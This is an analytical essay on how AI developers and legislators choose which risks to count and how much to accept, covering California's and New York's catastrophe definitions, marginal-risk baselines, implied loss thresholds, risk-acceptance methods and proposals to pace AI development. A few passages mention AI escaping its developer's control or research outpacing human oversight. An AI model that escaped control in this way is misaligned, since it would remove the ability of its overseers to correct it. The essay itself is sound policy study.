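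Someone could use a model to swing an election without killing anyone or causing economic losses. OpenAI's measure would not count that harm, however bad the manipulation, so it leaves out the aim of letting voters make up their own minds. OpenAI announced the change and gave a reason, so it did not hide the omission. But in giving that reason, it assumed that only deaths, injuries and economic losses count as severe, so it did not need to argue that elections matter less. The company may also have thought that tests before release reveal little about persuasion, since so much depends on who uses a model and how widely. That would be a reasonable argument about how to address the harm, and it would apply equally if the company had counted harm to elections as severe.

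In May 2026, OpenAI put much of the same danger back, as "harmful manipulation", in a new framework written in response to laws in California and the European Union. It described its work on the subject as exploratory. Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in the meantime, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list. This is some comfort to Christiano, because public authorities noticed a missing aim and restored it, though it took them thirteen months.

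Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks remain in the companies' own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. If he is right about competitive cost, companies drop some risks for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are to the public. However, he infers the filters from published documents, which are better evidence of what companies chose than of why.

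### What California and New York count as a catastrophe

Legislators also have to choose what to count, and citizens can vote them out. California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

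- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The current text of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026).

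Both states started with a higher casualty threshold. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set it at more than 100 people, and an earlier New York State Senate bill set it at 100 or more. Nothing about AI makes 50 the correct number. The definition also treats a serious injury the same as a death. Setting the thresholds at 50 casualties or $1 billion suggests a rough value of $20 million per casualty, which few voters are likely to have noticed.

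Other definitions of a very severe event use much higher lines. The Frontier Model Forum cites the British government's National Risk Register, and Maynard quotes OpenAI's definition from April 2025:

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Over 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage |
| UK National Risk Register | Over 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds or more |
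| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The choice between these thresholds can reverse the ranking of policies A and B. Policy A's accident kills 200 people, so counting only deaths, it is a catastrophe under California's definition but not under the British or OpenAI definitions. An official who wanted to make catastrophes as rare as possible would choose B under California's definition and A under either of the others.

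The single-incident requirement leaves out deaths that happen separately. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 5,000 people a year, one at a time, neither state's law would require anyone to treat this as a catastrophic risk, though by expected deaths it is far worse than A or B. The list also omits voter manipulation, so the European rules are more likely than California's to have brought it back into OpenAI's documents. The states can reply that these laws deal only with extreme dangers, and that other laws cover defective products and election fraud. That is reasonable if the other laws work, but a citizen who wants to know whether her aim is protected has to check them too.

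Legislators debated and passed these definitions in public and can amend them, so an aim they left out is easier to restore than one that a company left out. But SB 53 leaves each developer to define its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It also requires a state department to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but doesn't require this for the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a state office recommend changes to any part of the law from 2028.

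### Counting only the risk a model adds

Many AI companies count only added (marginal) risk, which they can calculate in five steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as search engines, textbooks and the AI models already on the market.
2. Estimate the risk if people have only the baseline.
3. Estimate the risk if they have the new model as well.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second.
5. Compare the difference with the largest increase the company will accept.

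Most of the trouble comes from the first step. If the baseline includes rivals' models, it rises whenever a rival releases one. Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack is 1% a year, and every company follows a rule that a new model may add at most 0.2 percentage points. Five companies release models in turn:

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added to the latest baseline | Added to the original 1% |
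|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Third | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fifth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Every model passes, yet the chance of an attack has doubled. If the baseline were fixed at the original 1%, only the first model would pass. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep" and acknowledges that marginal measures may allow it. It adds that one irresponsible company can raise the baseline for everyone.

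Marginal risk can become misleading even faster when models are close substitutes. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model alone would have raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 2%. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, although together they have doubled the chance of an attack.

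Small increases are also hard to detect. The Forum says that estimates of risk from frontier AI are mostly qualitative, or based on expert opinion instead of historical data. If the estimates are too rough to show an increase of 0.2 points, a company may report that each new model adds no measurable risk while the total grows unnoticed.

The argument for marginal measures is that a model should be judged by the harm it causes. Withholding a model that can only repeat what is in a library protects nobody and deprives people of the model's benefits. That loss could be large because, as the Forum notes, the biological skills that might help someone build a weapon are closely related to those that help discover drugs. A fixed baseline can also give absurd results. If a war raises the chance of a cyberattack from 1% to 1.5%, even a harmless model would fail a test against the original 1%. And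 a company that is alone in keeping to a fixed baseline may lose customers to less careful rivals.

When the Forum surveyed its members, most used a baseline that changed at least partly with the market. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. Microsoft compared its models with everything currently available, including models that anyone can download. Anthropic fixed its baseline at 2023 for its first assessment of a model, before safeguards. But it could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival reached the same capability, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to remain safer than that rival and call for regulation.

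OpenAI had a similar rule, which also required it to rigorously confirm that any relaxation would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A series of relaxations could each pass this test, as the five models did in the table, and still add up to a meaningful increase in total risk unless OpenAI also tracked their combined effect. A promise to be safer than a rival is weaker still, because a company can keep it with little effort if the rival has no safeguards.

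The Forum presents the choice as between a standard fixed in the past and a baseline that moves with whatever is available. California and New York use a third kind in part of their definition. They exclude the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). This baseline can rise when a scientist publishes a paper, but not simply because a competitor releases a chatbot. It still excludes what a library already provides, on the grounds that the model doesn't cause that risk, but it prevents companies from using each other's models as an excuse.

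One weakness of the exclusion is that it applies only to information, so it sets no baseline for a model that carries out an attack itself. Another is that if people copy a chatbot's answers onto ordinary websites, the information may count as available elsewhere. It will also get harder to estimate what people could do without AI as the years before anyone had it become more distant.

The Forum says that the public should help decide how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits, but it treats the choice of baseline as a matter for further research that would benefit from common practice across the industry. The public cannot know how much risk it has accepted until someone has chosen the baseline. Suppose citizens agree to an increase of 0.2 percentage points. If companies apply that figure to each new model, the chance of an attack could rise from 1% to 3% after ten releases. If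 they apply it to all the models together, the chance stays at or below 1.2%.

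## Checking what level of risk a threshold accepts

A company that has settled on a baseline still has to decide how much risk it will add, and it rarely publishes the answer. Most developers publish capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks and found that they generally contain no probabilities. Yet anyone who adopts such a threshold accepts whatever harm comes from models that fall just short of it. Outsiders can often roughly estimate that harm.

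### Recovering the accepted level of risk

Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended network on its own, and releases weaker models without them. Its best model below that line can't carry out a whole attack, but it can help criminals with parts of one. With hypothetical figures, the effect might look like this:

| | Without the model | With the model |
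|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 1.5% |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 15 |
| Losses at $10 million per success | $100 million | $150 million |

The company therefore accepts up to $50 million a year in added losses before its rule requires it to do anything. If N is the number of attempts, p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and L is the loss per success, then:

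added losses = N × (p₁ − p₀) × L

The company's staff may never have chosen the $50 million figure, or even calculated it. They may have drawn the line where their tests gave a clear result. But if they had drawn it lower, at a model that raises the success rate only to 1.1%, the company would have accepted $10 million a year and had to put safeguards on more of its models. Choosing between these lines means deciding how much crime to accept in return for cheaper and more useful models. By Christiano's definition, that trade-off is part of the aims, though the published rule is written only in terms of what a model can do.

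The company could reply that it accepts no harm because its weaker models cause none. This may be true, since the accepted loss is zero if no model below the threshold helps criminals. But then the company is claiming that the success rate stays at 1%, and it needs evidence for that.

The same calculation works above the threshold, where the company relies on safeguards. Suppose its next model would raise the success rate to 3% for any criminal who could use it freely. To keep added losses at $50 million, the safeguards must keep out three-quarters of the criminals. The remaining 250 attempts would then succeed 2 percentage points more often, which makes five extra successes. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain that any two of the accepted risk, the capability level and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. They observe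 that developers set their accepted risk implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders cannot work out what it is.

The risk accepted under a capability threshold can also change while the threshold stays the same. If criminals double their attempts to 2,000 a year, the same threshold allows $100 million in added losses, and nobody has to announce or defend the increase because the rule hasn't changed. A company that had committed to keeping added losses to $50 million would have to lower the threshold or strengthen its safeguards.

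### How uncertain the figure is

The $50 million depends heavily on a success rate that nobody can measure precisely. Changing only that input gives very different results:

| Success rate with the model | Added losses a year |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | $10 million |
| 1.5% | $50 million |
| 2% | $100 million |
| 3% | $200 million |

Researchers would need a lot of data to narrow this range. They would have to observe nearly 8,000 attempts with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of telling a 1.5% success rate from a 1% one, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Criminals in the example make only 1,000 attempts a year, so the model would be obsolete before researchers had enough data.

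Laboratory tests are quicker. The standard ones can show whether a model has a capability, but not how often people would use it or what would happen if they did. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report this in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. Records of past attacks seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Experts can supply estimates where data is missing, but they need some data to calibrate their judgement.

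The inputs also affect each other, although Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models treat them as independent. A model that makes attacks more likely to succeed will probably attract more attackers. If attempts rise to 2,000 as the success rate rises to 1.5%, criminals succeed 30 times a year instead of 10. That adds $200 million in losses, compared with $50 million if the number of attempts stayed the same.

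Even such an uncertain figure is useful. From a range of $10 million to $200 million, people can learn that the company accepts more than zero but less than billions, and they can see which estimate to argue about. A greater danger than the uncertainty is that a company will publish $50 million without the range.

### The case for starting with the risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would run the calculation in the other direction. Instead of drawing a capability line and discovering later what it accepts, they want companies to decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set the line:

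1. Define a risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model that traces how a model's capabilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Test new models for that capability, and require the safeguards when a model has it.

In the example, a society willing to accept only $20 million a year would want the threshold set at a model that raises the success rate to 1.2%.

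A risk threshold is attractive mainly because it concerns the harm itself. It also lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit. Without one, a company might spend heavily to prevent a small risk from cyberattacks while accepting a much larger one from biological weapons, just because different teams set the two capability thresholds. Committing to a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results for a model it wants to sell, that the risk was acceptable all along.

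Koessler and colleagues concede that risks from frontier AI are extremely hard to estimate, because severe incidents are rare and nobody understands the models well. A strict limit also encourages low estimates. If a company can release its model only if the estimate is below $50 million, its analysts will be under pressure to keep it below that figure. As one partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no assessor controls the total.

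They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. A company could find that its capability threshold permits more risk than its risk threshold allows, and still keep the capability threshold unchanged because the capability is very beneficial or because the company distrusts the estimate. This is sensible when estimates are poor, but it loses part of the advantage of committing in advance, since a company that dislikes a result can always call it unreliable. If the company had to publish both the estimate and its reason for setting it aside, outsiders could at least judge that reason.

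The threshold must also specify which dangers it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US regulator of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of flying debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which left the total about the same. An AI company that sets a separate limit for each danger accepts more total risk whenever it adds a danger, unless it tightens the other limits.

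### Ways to justify a figure

None of this settles whether a society should accept $50 million, $20 million or nothing. Regulators in other industries have mostly answered such questions by looking at what people already accept, weighing costs against benefits, or copying each other. They can also ask people directly.

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the first approach famous in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that a society reaches a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies by trial and error, so its behaviour reveals its preferences. He estimated from accident statistics that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. A regulator using this method would look for an involuntary activity with benefits similar to AI's and allow AI to be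 about as dangerous.

People often put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. A woman who drives to work on a dangerous road may have no bus to take. Her behaviour shows that she prefers driving to losing her job, but not that she thinks the road is safe enough.

Surveys of expressed preferences avoid this problem by asking people what they would accept. When the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues did this in 1978, respondents thought that many familiar activities and technologies should be safer than they were, which is evidence against inferring consent from behaviour. But survey respondents can demand more safety without giving anything up for it. Many people also have no settled view on whether a risk of 1 in 100,000 is much worse than 1 in 1,000,000, so the question itself may shape their answer.

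*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1981) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that people accept options, with all their risks, costs and benefits, rather than risks alone, so no level of risk is acceptable in general. In the cyber example, $50 million a year might be acceptable if the only alternative were to deny the model to everyone who defends a network. If the company could cut the added losses to $5 million by selling only to vetted security firms, accepting $50 million would look reckless. Whoever draws up the options therefore influences which level of risk seems acceptable, even if the public chooses the number.

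Cost-benefit analysis compares the gains and losses from each option. Suppose releasing the model without safeguards saves businesses $80 million a year and costs the victims of attacks $50 million. The analyst reports a net gain of $30 million. But the businesses that save money may not be the ones that criminals attack, and someone may reasonably object to making some people poorer so that others can be richer. Calculating the net gain does not establish that it is fair to offset one group's losses with another group's gains.

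Benefits are also harder to price than this suggests. Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, and measured aviation's benefit by airlines' revenue. A scientific discovery made with AI might help millions of people without adding much to the developer's revenue, so the same method could set the limit too strictly. It could also set the limit too loosely if much of the revenue came from products that left people worse off.

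Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied figures from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in 1 million a year, but regulators agree far less about accidents that kill many people. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the frequency they call acceptable ranges from 1 in 1 million a year, in a British rule on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion a year, in a Swiss rule on fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company could therefore borrow a limit 100,000 times looser than another and still truthfully say that it follows an established standard.

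### The British nuclear limits

Copying only the number from a risk threshold can lose important information, as an example from British nuclear safety shows. Koessler and colleagues report that the risk of death to a member of the public counts as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 "per plant-year" and as broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. These numbers are correct, but "per plant-year" is the wrong unit.

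The limits that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published in 2014 and revised in 2020 apply to the yearly risk that accidents on a site will kill any one person outside it. ONR adds up the risks from every facility on the site, and the upper limit for the total is 1 in 10,000. If that limit applied to each plant separately, a site with four plants could expose a neighbour to a risk of about 4 in 10,000 without exceeding it. ONR has separate limits for single facilities, and it calculates that a facility that just met them would expose a neighbour to a risk of about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit for the site.

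A limit per person also doesn't account for how many people are exposed. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year each, 1,000 neighbours would suffer an average of one death every ten years, while 100,000 would suffer ten a year. Regulators therefore need another limit for large accidents. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps the two individual limits and sets stricter ones, of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, for accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more.

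The upper limit also doesn't give an operator permission to run risks up to 1 in 10,000. British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which usually means until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The draft says the numerical framework has no legal status of its own. An old plant may even keep operating above the upper limit if its operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, though inspectors will want a plan and may consider shutting the plant down. Inspectors stop asking for improvements once the risk falls to the lower figure, but the draft says they should not treat that figure as a target. An AI company that adopted the 1 in 10,000 limit without the duty to keep reducing risk would have a much weaker rule.

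Britain's process for setting these limits may be more worth copying than the limits themselves. After a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1988) did so for nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses. Many of these came from organised interests, so they did not represent the public as a whole. But anyone who thought 1 in 10,000 was too high could challenge both the published figure and the published argument for it.

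### Limits on the risk of extinction

Limits on each person's risk work poorly for a danger that threatens everyone at once, because they don't distinguish extinction from many separate deaths. If each of 8 billion people has a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death a year, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year. That could mean 8,000 people dying separately each year, or a one in a million chance each year that humanity dies out. Someone who cares about future generations will think the second is far worse.

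Few researchers have put a number on how much extinction risk would be acceptable, and their figures differ greatly. The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, once feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in a 1959 interview with him that he would have stopped the work if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to similarly calculate the chance of losing control of their systems.

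The economist Charles Jones reached far higher figures in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but he was working out what different assumptions imply, not recommending a limit. He supposed that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and asked how long a society should use it before stopping. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, the society should use AI for 40 years and accept about a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it should stop after four or five years, accepting a risk of about 4%.

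Jones's two societies face the same technology and the same danger. They differ only in how much they value becoming richer once they are already well off, and the one that values it more accepts about eight times as much risk. An adviser who reported either figure as the result of a model would be choosing an aim for everyone, including people not yet born, whom Jones's calculation doesn't consider separately.

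### Who sets the limits for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The commitments allow a company to define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model, so it can keep its promise without stating a probability. Governments at the summit also said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk, but Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that no generally accepted set had appeared. Six of the companies they looked at had not yet published their promised frameworks.

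The frameworks that existed supplied only parts of the calculation. Magic, which builds AI for programming, set one of its limits at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. Meta referred to software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An outsider would still have to estimate how many attackers would try and how often they would succeed. Other companies used words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which make the risk even harder to estimate. Several developers have since revised their frameworks.

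Legislators have been only a little more specific. California's law sets a minimum severity for a catastrophe but no probability, referring only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. A company that considers a 1 in 1,000 chance immaterial and one that sets its limit at 1 in 1,000,000 could both claim to follow the law.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires developers who sign it to explain how they will decide whether each large-scale risk is acceptable, justify their criteria, and go ahead only if the risk meets them. For each risk, they must normally define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and they may add estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin. But the Code does not set an acceptable level of risk, so each developer proposes its own and defends it to European officials. The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling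 without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what that is.

### Whether developers should set their own limits

Developers can argue that they know their models best. They see how customers use them and which safeguards fail. In the cyber example, the company is probably best placed to estimate how far its model raises the success rate. But Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have intelligence about attackers and the weaknesses of likely targets, which matters just as much for estimating the number of attempts and the size of the losses. Even with perfect knowledge of every input, someone would still have to decide whether $50 million a year is too much.

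Developers can also act faster than legislatures. A law that named a particular capability could be out of date within months, which is a good reason not to write capability thresholds into law. A limit on risk would stay current for longer. If a legislature set the accepted loss at $50 million, the company could revise its capability threshold with each new model while the law stayed the same. The regulator would then need enough expertise to check the company's estimates, which would be expensive and might delay releases.

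Some of the evidence has to stay secret, since a test report on how a model disabled a hospital's computers could help someone do the same. But the company can publish the loss it accepts and show the dangerous details only to inspectors. Citizens could not then check the estimate themselves, though they could still say the loss is too high.

The main objection to developers setting the limit is that they receive the revenue while other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose releasing the model without safeguards earns the company an extra $20 million a year, costs victims $50 million and benefits nobody else. A company that looked only at its own accounts would release it, even though society would lose $30 million a year overall. People whose jobs depend on a release will also tend to find its risks easier to accept, even if they estimate those risks honestly. The company would have more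 reason to consider victims' losses if victims could sue for them, but a victim may be unable to prove that the attacker used its model, and no company could compensate everyone after a large enough catastrophe.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to do it through a democratic process. Until regulators do, Campos and colleagues ask developers to state openly how much risk they accept, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The question of who should set the limits is still unsettled, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has surveyed people about it.

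A government that wants its country to lead in AI may press its regulators for a loose limit, and officials can choose a figure as quietly as a company can. Giving them the decision helps citizens only if regulators publish the figure and their reasons. A citizen who learns that her government accepts $50 million a year in added losses can demand $20 million instead, but she can't tell whether she disagrees with a rule that only bars models from giving "significant" help to attackers.

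## Checking which options are offered and what happens if none is chosen

A citizen who wants to cut the accepted loss from $50 million a year to $20 million needs someone to propose it. If her government asks only whether to keep or scrap a company's present rule, voting to scrap it may leave her with no limit at all. What she can achieve depends on the menu (the options she can choose from) and the default (what happens if no option wins).

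### Power over the menu

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He observed that political opponents, unlike college debaters, rarely agree on the question before they argue, because whoever decides what the question is gains an advantage.

Schattschneider thought much of politics was a struggle over how many people take part in a dispute. If a company's managers and safety testers disagree about releasing a model, the managers may prefer to settle it in a meeting, while a tester who thinks she will lose there has a reason to talk to a journalist. Schattschneider wrote the book partly to defend political parties, which can take up a neglected issue and bring it to the public, much as Christiano hopes they will. But the public agenda is crowded, and a party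 that takes up one issue usually has to drop another.

Two years later, in "Two Faces of Power", Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised political scientists who measured power by who got their way in open disputes. They argued that people also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up, which they later called "nondecision-making". Suppose a legislative committee votes on ten amendments to an AI bill, and consumer groups win eight of the votes. If the chair refused to schedule the one amendment that would have stopped companies from selling the most dangerous models, counting votes would overstate the groups' power.

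This idea is hard to test because an issue that nobody raises leaves no record, and a researcher who looks for suppressed issues can easily find the ones she cares about herself. She has a better case if she can produce a draft amendment that the chair ignored or a petition that thousands of people signed. Without such evidence, she can't rule out that the issue is missing because hardly anyone wanted it.

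### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed how much power comes from controlling which options are offered. In their model, a single agenda setter makes one proposal, which voters can only accept or reject. If a majority rejects it, the default takes effect. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who want to spend more than most voters do. An AI developer is more likely to want weaker rules than the public does, so the agenda setter in the example here wants less regulation than voters do, not more.

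Suppose people can rank every AI policy by strictness, from 0 for no rules to 100 for a complete ban. The median voter wants 60, with as many people preferring a stricter policy as a laxer one. The setter wants 25. Each voter prefers the option closer to her ideal and accepts the proposal if the two are equally close. Under these assumptions, a proposal passes if the median voter accepts it.

If the default is 10, it is 50 points from the 60 she wants, so she will accept anything stricter. The setter proposes 25, which is 35 points from 60, and wins. If the default is 50, it is only 10 points from 60, and she will accept nothing below 50, so the setter's best option is to leave the default in place. Changing the default from 10 to 50 therefore raises the outcome from 25 to 50, although she wants 60 in both cases.

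The same reasoning gives the result for any default:

| Default | What the median voter will accept | Policy the setter can get |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 100 | 25 |
| 30 | 30 to 90 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 to 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 50 to 70 | 50 |
| 90 | 30 to 90 | 30 |
| 100 | 20 to 100 | 25 |

The lower half of the table shows that a very strict default helps the setter as much as a very lax one, because the median voter dislikes a complete ban more than she dislikes weak rules. The worse the default is for the voter, the more power the setter has, whether the default is too strict or too lax.

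Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that asks voters to pay for a new bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. Yet if a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one. They also show that voters can be better off when officials can raise some tax without a vote. If officials need approval for every dollar, rejecting a school budget means having no schools, and voters will accept a very large budget to avoid that. Similarly, a regulator that could impose a moderate AI rule on its own authority could strengthen the public's position, because people could reject a weak proposal and still have a rule.

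Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where the amount a school district could spend without a vote (the fallback) depended on its tax base in 1916 and was zero in many districts. If school boards have the power described in the model, the districts with the lowest fallback should spend the most, other things being equal. If rival proposals compete freely, the fallback should make no difference. Romer and Rosenthal were still working on the test in 1978.

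The setter's power in the model depends on nobody else being able to make a proposal. If a rival could offer 60, the median voter would choose it over 25, whatever the default was. This is the best defence of Christiano's position, since he relies on parties to compete in this way. The model also allows only one vote, whereas real voters could reject 25 in the hope of a better offer later. But if the default is that companies carry on building, then by the time of the second vote they may have released the models that voters wanted to prevent.

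In one respect, the problem may be worse for AI than Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests, because they assume that the law fixes the default and the setter cannot change it. A developer that releases an AI system before any rule exists has changed the default, and people who later debate the rule have to start from a world in which customers already depend on the system.

### Plott and Levine's flying club

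An agenda can also affect the result when every option stays on the list and the default plays no part. Plott and Levine had an opportunity to observe this, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), when their large flying club had to choose which aircraft to own. They had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about the rest and had a single meeting to decide by majority vote.

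The voting process that Plott and Levine studied asks people to choose between sets of options, one step at a time. A much smaller club shows why the order of the questions matters. It has nine members and three possible fleets:

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Small planes | Mixed | Large planes |
| 2 | Mixed | Small planes | Large planes |
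| 3 | Large planes | Mixed | Small planes |

Suppose each member always votes for the set of options that contains her favourite. If the chair first asks whether to buy only small planes or at least some large ones, the members choose some large ones by five votes to four. They then choose the mixed fleet over the all-large fleet by six to three. But if the chair first asks whether to have one kind of plane or a mixture, they choose one kind by seven to two, and then small planes over large ones by six to three. Their preferences are the same in both cases. A majority would choose the mixed fleet over either alternative, yet in the second case the first vote eliminates it.

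Plott and Levine wanted to know whether the real club's decision was an accident, so they built a theory of how people vote on sets of options and ran experiments. The theory treats the rule each person uses to choose between sets as a matter of chance and predicts the group's vote from the probabilities. The results indicated that the club's decision was no accident. Plott and Levine concluded that within a range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They said they did not know how wide the range was or exactly why the influence worked.

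People can defend themselves against an agenda setter by looking ahead. In the second meeting, the three members who want large planes could foresee that "one kind" would lead to small planes, their last choice. If they vote for a mixture instead, it wins by five to four. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reports that earlier theorists, who considered only one type of agenda, found that a setter is close to a dictator when people vote for what they like at each step, and much weaker when they vote strategically. With all the types of agenda that parliaments commonly use, the setter regains some influence even over strategic voters.

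Looking ahead also requires knowing which decisions come next. A legislator can find this in the order of business, but someone who answers a regulator's consultation usually cannot know which question her answer will lead to, or whether the regulator will treat support for "strong safeguards" as opposition to a ban.

### Four proposals about the pace of AI

Between October 2025 and September 2026, four prominent proposals dealt with how companies should develop the most powerful AI. Each offered some options, left out others and rested on an assumption about what happens in the meantime. None put its options to a vote, and no single body controlled all four.

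The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that companies will develop superintelligence safely and controllably. The Institute's reasons range from economic disempowerment to human extinction, and in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* it also objects that companies are proceeding without broad public consent.

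Under the prohibition, nobody could build superintelligence while people disagreed about it. Someone who wants it never to exist can sign the statement, since the public need never support building it, and so can someone who wants it in thirty years. The statement doesn't offer an option for a person who would accept some danger to get new medicines sooner. Even if most citizens came to agree with her, the prohibition would remain until scientists reached a consensus on its safety. The scientists would also need to know how safe is safe enough, which is itself a choice of aims, and the statement doesn't give a threshold.

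Employees of the AI companies wrote the second proposal, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools to slow down if it ever became necessary. The signatories wrote that AI might soon automate its own research and advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They also explained that intense pressure from competitors keeps each company from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the same problem.

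The default in the letter is therefore that companies keep building at full speed unless governments later decide to use the tools. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is one of its strengths, because people could sign it without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether the time to slow down has come. Among the signatories, Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague of his promised to fight any attempt to pause forever.

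Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of losing control of AI, objected to how the letter presents the choice. One sentence begins "To realize AI's potential" and says society may need to buy time for security and oversight. Soares argued that this opening assumes AI is a good thing that needs some extra care. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but defended the letter, because many fewer people would have signed it if it had used the word "stop".

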